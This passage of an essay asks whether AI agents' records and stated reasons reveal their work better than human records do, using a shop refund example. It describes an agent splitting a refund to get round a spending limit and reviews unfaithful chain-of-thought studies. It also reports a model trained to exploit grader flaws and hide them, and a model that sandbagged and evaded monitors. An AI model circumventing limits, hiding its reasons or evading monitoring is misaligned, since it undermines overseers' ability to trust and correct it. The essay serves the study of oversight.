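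Suppose the shop recorded a clerk in this way while she dealt with the customer who had paid £120 twice. The recording and the payment system's log would together contain her search, the blocked refund, the two refunds of £60 and her message to the customer. They would show what she did about as well as the agent's trace shows what the agent did. The recording might even contain a sentence she typed and then deleted.

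The recording would be much weaker on the information the clerk acted on. A harness can save the model's whole input, but a screenshot shows only what was on the clerk's screen, not which parts she read, what she remembered of earlier refunds or what her supervisor had told her that morning. Better recording of people's computers therefore closes most of the gap between people and agents in recorded actions, but less of the gap in recorded inputs.

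Meta's programme also lacks the safeguards that persuade pilots to accept an observer. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company would not use the data to assess performance. But US staff cannot opt out, according to *Why every click you make at work*, an academic's commentary for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Employees called the programme "dystopian" and worried that it would capture passwords, health information or their immigration status. Elsewhere the law can restrict such recording. The French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system, after unions in four other countries made parallel complaints.

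### What still escapes

Spoken conversation is one of the largest omissions from automatic records of human work. The emergency doctors spent about a quarter of their shifts talking to staff or on the phone, and an audit log contains none of those conversations. They go unrecorded mainly because of the setting. If the same doctors had consulted each other through a messaging program, they would have left a written record, as two agents might.

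Some kinds of work are also hard to record because they depend on bodily skill. Video of an operation shows the surgeon's hands, but not how firm the tissue felt or how hard she pulled. Instruments can measure some of this, and may do so more accurately than the worker's own account. For example, observational data showed that hospital staff were forcing too much air into patients' lungs without realising it. A programmer or a refund clerk uses little bodily skill, and a software agent uses none, so it would be unfair to treat the difficulty of recording surgery as evidence that people in general are less legible than agents.

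Glances are a harder case, because people glance at screens as well as at patients and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use eye tracking, motion capture and location sensors to check audit logs. An eye tracker could show that the clerk looked at the line about the manager's approval, but not whether she took it in. Records of human work have this gap wherever people work, because nobody can list everything a person noticed.

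Some human work also goes unrecorded because people deliberately hide it. The RTÉ commentary draws on research into platform workers, such as delivery riders, whose apps monitor them constantly. These workers move their resistance to places the employer cannot see, including quiet networks where they share what they have worked out about the system. In those networks, they probably share many of the adjustments that a safety researcher would most like to know about, and closer monitoring may lead them to hide more.

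An agent can do less off the record than a person can, because its actions go unrecorded only where the recording has gaps, as with the short-lived processes that Wong and Chen's collector missed. A clerk who discovers that two refunds of £60 get round the limit can tell a colleague over lunch, and the shop may never find out. If an agent saves the same trick in a memory note, the note is in the trace.

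## Does the record show why the agent acted as it did?

The trace of the refund run does not show why the model split the refund instead of asking a manager. To find out, someone can look at the model's internal computation, the text it wrote before acting, or the explanation it gives when asked afterwards. People often mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

### Computation, reasoning text and later explanation

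The computation is the arithmetic that turns the model's input into its next token. The harness cannot record it, and even a full record would be an enormous list of numbers that nobody could read directly.

The reasoning text is also called the chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But it can also write text that has little influence on what it does next.

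If an agent is asked later why it did something, its explanation comes from a new run. If the shop's manager asked the next morning why the agent had split the refund, the harness would give the model the old trace and the manager's question, and the model would write an answer from those.

Suppose the reasoning text before the split reads, "The limit applies to each refund, so two refunds of £60 should work." The model's explanation the next morning is that it split the sum to get the customer her money quickly. Either, both or neither of these accounts could be right. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the behaviour. A model's reasoning text might be faithful when its later explanation is not, so researchers have to test the two separately.

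### The hint experiment

Because the model's computation is hard to read, researchers usually test reasoning text indirectly. They plant a possible cause in the model's input and check whether the text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test by Turpin and colleagues, who used prompts containing a bias, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning text did not mention it. Young's own version has four steps.

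1. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher repeats the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning text and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

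The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with each type of hint. One type only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, so it gave the models no text to acknowledge. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to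 do with model size.

The type of hint and the method of judging both mattered a good deal. Young also tried a method that first searches the text for telltale words, then passes only the unmatched cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
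| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question mark this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives the professor's opinion. A model can mention that opinion and then present the answer as its own conclusion. The word search counted any mention as an acknowledgement, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young did not compare either method with cases labelled by hand, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

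The test's results can vary widely even for one model. Among answers influenced by a hint, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39 per cent of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often reasoning text omits a cause in everyday work. Even on Young's figure, though, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the influenced answers.

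Models more often acknowledged hints that involved cheating than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. This might reassure an investigator who is looking for misconduct, but it is a problem for anyone who studies normal work, which depends on helpful cues that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

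Some features of the test make models look less faithful than they are. An answer may change by chance, in which case the reasoning text is right not to mention the hint. Moving the suggested answer to the top of the list changed only 186 answers in almost 6,000 runs, so chance probably explains few of the cases. It could explain a larger share of the 650 cases in which the hint referred to an earlier conversation. A 2026 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option, and the text might then accurately record how it did so.

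Another objection is that these tests do not look inside the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who remark that the tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably justifies an answer the model reached some other way. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

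Whether the record shows why an agent acted also depends on which text the harness keeps. Young searched the reasoning text and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, so they may just have been brief. Either way, if a provider withholds the reasoning text, the shop loses the part of the output most likely to mention what influenced the model.

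A trace with the full context would at least contain the hint, as Hagar's traces contained the inserted memories. But a list of everything in the input that might have influenced the refund, such as the error message or the customer's tone, would not show which of these did.

### Tracing a sum inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model combines the two results and outputs 95.

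The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two pathways. The reply describes the method schools teach, not the one the researchers found, though a reader who checked the arithmetic would find no error. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

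That explanation came afterwards. The researchers also traced three examples of reasoning text. In one, the model accurately described what it was doing, which was taking a square root. The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation. In the other, the user had suggested a final answer, and the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate figure that would fit.

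An ordinary trace would expose the false claim about the calculator, because it would contain no calculator call, but it would not show the backward working, because the written steps looked like a normal calculation.

An agent may also act as it does because of its training, which the trace doesn't record. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning them. For example, the system gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that represented these flaws. When they suppressed the features, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48 to about 12 per cent. A reader could not have learned the reason for the extra verse from the user's request for a poem, and the model had learned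 not to mention it.

These methods have severe limits. The researchers trace a computation by building a simplified replacement for the model, then test their findings by suppressing or boosting features in the original. They report that this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the cosine example, they could not explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

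Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. The two teams' models may use different methods, or the teams' tools may have revealed different aspects of a similar one.

The agent may also have acted for more than one reason. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway led from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they investigated, so an explanation that named only one could be true but incomplete.

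### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of its internal states a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token, their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that token at some point, on average over many contexts. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

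They then divided the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of such patterns and the remainder. The reportable part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. But when they swapped this part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder had the same result in only 5 per cent. A small part of the model's internal state therefore accounted for most of what it could report.

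Much routine processing does not depend on that part. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. In another test, the model continued a text and broke the lines at about the right width, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. So a correct answer to a later question does not show that the same internal state guided the original behaviour.

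Other results are more encouraging for people who hope to learn from reasoning text. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model never wrote "spider", but the lens showed the word. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Conclusions that take more than one step seem to depend heavily on states the model could put into words. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the model still conversed normally without these states but lost its more complex abilities. However, a model may not write down a step that it could put into words, as the spider example shows.

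The lens detects only concepts whose name is a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. Even at double strength, only 101 of the 192 swaps in one set had the expected effect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is some independent support. But all these methods need access to the model's internals. A shop that pays to use another company's model doesn't have that, so it could not use them to investigate the refund.

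### When a model needs to write things down

An optimist can accept all of this and still defend reasoning text as a record of longer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing anything down, so its explanation that it carried the 1 plays no part in the calculation. But a model that has to reconcile 300 payments cannot do the whole job in the computation behind one token, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Someone who reads that text is reading part of the process. The hint experiment is weak evidence about such tasks, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing down any working.

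Optimists can also argue that reasoning text need not be perfect to be useful. In reviewing earlier research, Young distinguishes a strict requirement, that the text mirror the computation, from a weaker one, that it correlate with behaviour that matters for safety. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended a similar position in a 2025 post called *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. A 2026 conference paper, *A positive case for faithfulness*, argues that models' explanations help predict their behaviour.

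This reply depends on whether the task requires written reasoning. To test this, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. According to Young, they found that how much the text influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake in its reasoning, the answer evidently did not depend on that step.

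Models can also work out more than one might expect without writing down the steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any working. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive stages of the computation. As models improve, they may be able to do more tasks without written steps.

The optimist's reply is therefore strongest for long and difficult problems. Splitting £120 into halves is easy, and a model could probably do it without any written reasoning. Many adjustments in normal work are about as simple, so reasoning text may be least dependable for the small, routine decisions that Safety-II researchers most want to understand.

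### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

AI companies use reasoning text to watch for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour from the record, including the reasoning text. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring reasoning text valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has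 tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports lower monitorability than in Sol at most output lengths.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. If the flags depend partly on reasoning text, some of the decrease could reflect less revealing text instead of better behaviour.

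One of OpenAI's caveats supports the optimist. The company found no evidence that Astra was hiding one line of reasoning inside text about something else, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check models without relying on their reasoning text.

Future designs could weaken the optimist's case further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This allows more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried mainly about other companies, rather than Astra itself, taking the technique further until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all.

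### What a recorded reason is evidence of

Suppose again that the reasoning text before the split reads, "The limit applies to each refund, so two refunds of £60 should work." If the provider has returned the text unaltered, the manager can be certain that the model wrote it before the two calls and that it was in the model's input when it made them. The text is also good evidence that the model had represented the limit and a way around it, so the split was probably not an accident. The two calls match the text exactly, which strengthens this inference.

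The text is much weaker evidence that nothing else mattered. An angry message from the customer or a habit from training may also have contributed, and the experiments give little reason to expect that either would have appeared in the text.

When the reasoning text is silent about a hint, how much a reader can infer depends on how often models acknowledge what influences them. Suppose that 1,000 questions each include a hint, that the hint changes the answer to 300 of them, and that the text never credits a hint that had no effect. Before reading the text, the chance that the hint changed a given answer is 30 per cent. If models acknowledge 70 per cent of the effective hints, roughly Young's average, 790 texts will not mention the hint, and the hint will have changed the answer in 90 of those cases, or 11 per cent. If they acknowledge 25 per cent, as Chen and colleagues found for Claude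 3.7 Sonnet, 925 texts will not mention the hint, and it will have changed the answer in 225 of those cases, or 24 per cent. Silence is therefore moderately informative at the higher rate and almost worthless at the lower one, and the manager will seldom know which rate applies to the shop's agent.

The model's explanation from the next morning is weaker evidence than the reasoning text, because it came too late to have influenced the refund. If the explanation gives saving the customer time as the reason, the manager can check the trace for any mention of urgency, or run the agent again without the customer's complaint about delay. Without such a check, the explanation is only a plausible guess, even though it comes from the model that did the work.

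## Are people any better at explaining their own work?

If a clerk had split the refund, the shop's manager could have asked her why, and would probably have trusted her answer more than the agent's. People explain their actions fluently, but since the 1970s psychologists have collected evidence that the causes people name are sometimes not the ones that influenced them.

### Causes that people fail to report

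Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers could compare what had influenced people's behaviour with what people said had influenced it. In the best-known experiment, which was their own, they asked passers-by in a shopping centre to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. The hint experiments on language models likewise compare a known influence with the model's own explanation.

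People may also fail to notice that they have changed. In a 1967 study by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat was fake and stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a group who knew the sounds meant nothing did, but when asked, they did not report being less afraid. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. The writers' opinions moved towards what they had written, but they reported that they had held the new opinion all along. A nurse whose practice had changed in a similar way might sincerely tell an interviewer that she had always worked like this.

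People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His accent and mannerisms appealed to people who saw the warm interview and irritated those who saw the cold one. A manager who says she rejected a job applicant because of his mannerisms may have disliked the mannerisms because she disliked him.

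Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour mainly with common-sense theories about what usually causes it. Position, unlike quality, is not a plausible reason for choosing stockings. When the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, the theory gives the right answer, even though the person has not observed her own thinking. If the clerk said she had split the refund because the customer was upset, she might well be right. She would be less likely to mention that the refund button was easier to find than the one for contacting a manager.

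Johansson, Hall and colleagues took this further in 2005 with experiments on what they called choice blindness. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one version. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

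Both lines of research have critics. Peters points out that the participants never gave reasons for their original choice, so the experiment does not show that they would have misreported them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper might accurately report that she compared two pairs and hesitated, without knowing what caused her to choose one over the other. Earlier critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's other studies found clear evidence that people had access to such processes.

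These objections weaken the claim that people know nothing about their own thinking. They are less useful to a safety researcher, who usually wants to know which factor decided the outcome.

### When self-reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later work, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon asked when people's reports of their own thinking are good evidence. They argued that someone who thinks aloud during a task can report quite accurately what she is attending to, because the thoughts are already in her mind. If a researcher asks her to explain each step, she has to work out an answer, which can change how she does the task. If the researcher asks much later what she was thinking, she may have forgotten and have to reconstruct it.

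A model's reasoning text resembles a person thinking aloud, and its explanation the next morning resembles an interview held well after the work. For both people and models, the earlier report is usually better evidence, but it tends to reveal little about practised skills because they take so little attention. An experienced clerk, for example, might split a refund as automatically as she types her password. However, people seldom think aloud at work unless a researcher asks them to, whereas some agents produce reasoning text on every run.

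### The argument for equal standards

If people cannot fully explain their decisions either, it may be unfair to demand that machines do so. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They wrote before today's agents existed, about tools that help decide things like loans and parole, but their argument can apply to agents too.

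1. People cannot reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations.
2. We nevertheless accept such reasons as adequate explanations, even from judges.
3. Algorithms can provide explanations of a similar kind.
4. The standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes the decision.
5. It is therefore a double standard to demand an account of an algorithm's inner workings when we would accept reasons from a person.

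A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing, but nobody can inspect the process that produced those weights. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues cite a comparable explanation from an algorithm, a car insurer's message telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done 10 per cent or less of her driving at night.

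They accepted that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. The optimist's case for agent traces is an argument of that kind.

How much explanation is enough depends on its purpose. The driver mainly needs to know whether the insurer's decision was right and what she could change. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves goals such as fairness better than transparency does. But someone studying normal work wants to know why refunds get split, and an excellent justification for splitting them may not mention the actual cause. Reasons that would satisfy a court or a customer can therefore fail to answer the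 researcher's question, whether a clerk or an agent gives them.

### How well people think they understand each other

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions. In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a professional or an algorithm makes a particular decision. Half had to explain the process in detail first.

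| Decision | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is, from a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a patient has a disease, from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for people far more than the ratings for algorithms. The average fell by 2.13 points for the judge and by 0.93 for the algorithm that did the same job.

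Bonezzi and colleagues attribute much of this to projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the professional does the same. In a further experiment, people's confidence that they understood how they would assess a defendant correlated at 0.76 with their confidence about a judge, but only at 0.48 with their confidence about an algorithm. In another, some people were first asked to describe how they differed from a radiologist. When they then tried to explain the radiologist's work, their ratings fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for people who had not described the differences.

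These experiments measured confidence, but not whether the explanations were correct. The participants were also members of the public, who may know little about reading scans. A second radiologist might be right to rate her own understanding highly.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that we may harm society by holding algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people whom we only think we understand. According to a commentary from the British Psychological Society, that conclusion depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate in each field.

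### Two arguments for a higher standard

Critics of Zerilli and colleagues can accept that people are opaque and still reject equal standards for people and algorithms. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) begins with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Explaining this by saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would leave out the design fault.

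1. Important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, as Zerilli and colleagues agree.
2. To understand some failures, investigators need details of the system's design.
3. Engineers can often provide those details for an algorithm, and can change the design, but nobody can do the same for a human brain.
4. Algorithms should therefore meet a higher standard by default.

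Other considerations can override the default, for example if it would prevent people from using a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough. Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about systems whose behaviour cannot be explained by beliefs and reasons at all.

1. An explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons is genuine only if it helps to predict what the system will do.
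2. Some networks depend on combinations of inputs, such as the colours of several pixels, that do not correspond to any belief a person could state.
3. A simplified explanation may misrepresent what such a network computes, and nobody can verify it.
4. For these systems we can only explain the design, which is more than we ask of people.

The first argument applies well to most of an agent's software. An investigator can read the harness's code, the shop's instructions and the rule in the refund tool, and the shop can change all three. It applies less well to the model, because even the model's developers can explain only a small part of its computation. The second argument is based on image recognition and may apply less to agents that use language. If the agent "believed" that the limit applied to each refund separately, we would expect it to split a £150 refund too, and the shop could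 test this by running it again.

### Reasons that people then live up to

Peters, whose account of choice blindness appears above, objects that the argument for equal standards ignores what happens after a person gives a reason.

1. The reason a person gives may not have caused her decision.
2. By giving it, however, she commits herself to it, and others will criticise her if she later acts inconsistently.
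3. She therefore tends to act on that reason in future, so it becomes a real cause of her decisions and makes them easier to predict.
4. A program that explains an algorithm's decisions does not change the algorithm in this way.
5. Human decisions are therefore sometimes more transparent than algorithmic ones.

Later experiments on choice blindness support the third step. When participants chose between the same faces again, they kept selecting the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions and found that the resulting change in their views could last at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

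If Peters is right, interviews can change the work they are meant to describe. A clerk who tells a researcher that she splits refunds only for upset customers may do so from then on, whatever she did before. The change is not always for the better. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen describes having to report a philosophy department's results to legislators and the public, though the teachers valued qualities that were hard to measure, such as intellectual humility. Nguyen argues that such demands push experts towards goals that sound good to outsiders.

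Peters also infers that people mostly act in line with the reasons they give, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, since few people follow a recruiter's decisions closely enough to notice. He acknowledges that he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. His conclusion is therefore modest, and in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) he suggests that requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its results in science may be too demanding.

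The fourth step does not quite fit AI agents. Peters was writing about separate programs that explain an algorithm, whereas an agent's model produces both the action and the explanation. A reason the model writes during a run may therefore influence the rest of that run, but an explanation it gives the manager the next morning will not affect that afternoon's runs unless the harness saves it. The shop could add the reason to the agent's standing instructions, but a clerk carries her reasons into later work without that help.

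### Hidden processes that people share

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI can explain itself as well as people can, but denies that this makes equal standards appropriate.

1. Whether we should accept a decision-maker's hidden processes depends on how stable, uniform and safe they are.
2. Human processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much alike from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.
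3. AI should therefore meet a higher standard of transparency, even if it explains itself equally well.

Hill says this is not a double standard, because he would demand the same of a new kind of human whose mind was equally unfamiliar. He gives discrimination as one example, arguing that people are racist in predictable ways, but an opaque AI system may find new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it.

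The stocking experiment offers Hill some support, although he does not use it. Shoppers could not report the effect of position, but a shopkeeper who knew about it could predict their choices without asking them. However, Hill gives no measurements to support his claim that human processes are more uniform.

### What colleagues know about each other

One worker can be more legible than another even if both are equally bad at explaining themselves. An experienced clerk may know why another clerk split a refund, because she has had the same training, dealt with the same queues and learned what the supervisor will tolerate. Peters notes that experts' automatic habits often began as explicit lessons, and that an expert may later forget the reasons for them. A colleague who had the same lessons may still remember those reasons. People also have similar bodies, so anyone who has worked a night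 shift knows something about the mistakes others make at five in the morning.

This knowledge relies partly on projection, and Bonezzi and colleagues found that projection can make people overconfident. Projection is probably more accurate between two clerks than between a member of the public and a judge. But coworkers can share blind spots. The hospital staff who forced too much air into patients' lungs would probably have seen nothing odd in each other's technique.

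Models have presumably learned many of the same norms from human text, which contains a great deal about customers, managers and spending limits, so a clerk's guess about why the agent split the refund may often be reasonable. The agent's own explanation is harder to trust. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people explain their own actions with common theories about why people act. Models learn those theories from text, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe addition the way schools teach it. But the theories were developed to explain people, so they are more likely to be right about a clerk, even by luck, than about a model.

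In one respect, an agent may be more predictable than Hill's argument suggests. AI systems differ from one another, but every run of the shop's agent may use the same model, so a habit that someone finds in one run is likely to recur in others, whereas other clerks may not share one clerk's habit. However, the provider could replace the model overnight, and what the staff had learned about the old one might no longer apply.

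## What context and meaning can a complete record leave out?

One clerk can often make sense of another's work because she knows the office, the customers and the supervisor. Sociologists who studied workplace records found that record-keepers rely on readers having this knowledge. An outsider could therefore have every page of a file, or every line of a trace, and still not understand what had happened. This is the sceptic's most serious argument, because it would apply even if the trace had no gaps and the agent's stated reasons were always faithful.

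### Records that insiders write for each other

Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The researchers relied on the clinic's patient folders, which were poorly suited to this. Basic facts such as a patient's occupation were often missing, and many notes were too brief for a stranger to follow. The chapter on this problem is titled "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records".

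The good reasons come from how the clinic used its folders. Staff wrote for colleagues who knew the patients, the writer and the clinic's routines, and who could fill in what the notes left out. They also had to be able to show, if asked, that the clinic had treated the patient properly. Neither purpose required facts that a visiting researcher could count. A 2011 blog post, *Why do people expect the truth from case records?*, argues that in health and social care, a note that puts the staff in a good light still reminds them of what really happened, while other readers may understand it quite differently.

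Garfinkel also noticed that his own assistants, who transferred the folders' contents to a standard coding sheet, interpreted unclear entries using what they already knew about how clinics work. The coding was supposed to reveal how the clinic worked, but the results partly reflected the coders' assumptions. Agreement between two coders would not have exposed this, since both might have assumed the same thing.

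Later studies found similar habits elsewhere in medicine. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, found that most of nurses' administrative records end up in the patient's medical record, while most of the clinical records they find more useful do not. Heath and Luff (2009), in *Documents and professional practice*, reversed Garfinkel's title to "'bad' organisational reasons for 'good' clinical records". They found that British family doctors kept very short notes because another doctor could infer the rest, such as a symptom from the drug prescribed for it. A computer system that required more uniform entries suited this practice badly, and doctors kept using paper alongside it.

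Part of this argument does not apply to agents. A harness records every tool call, even if it would embarrass someone, and does not leave out details because colleagues already know them. But readers still need to know the shop to tell whether splitting a refund was routine or alarming. Without that knowledge they have to guess, as the coders did. In *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, Rawls explains that people at work understand each other through expectations they take for granted, so researchers have to enter the workplace to learn them.

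### Procedures, plans and repair stories

Suchman (1983), an anthropologist who studied office work, argued that a reader who lacks this knowledge cannot get it from the organisation's written procedures. No procedure specifies everything that people must do to carry it out, and adding more detail is "an endless task". Staff work out what the procedure means in each case, and she regarded that as part of the job.

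In one of her examples, clerks in an accounting office were handling an overdue invoice with some of its paperwork missing. Once they had established that the company owed the money, they paid it and filled in the missing documents afterwards. An auditor reading the finished file would have thought the clerks had followed the procedure step by step, whereas an agent's trace would show the real order.

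Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* makes the same point about plans. A canoeist may plan her route through a set of rapids, but on the water she responds to the current. Her plan helps put her in a good position but doesn't determine each stroke. Some agents also write a plan before they start, and a reader who finds one in the trace should not assume that it determined each step.

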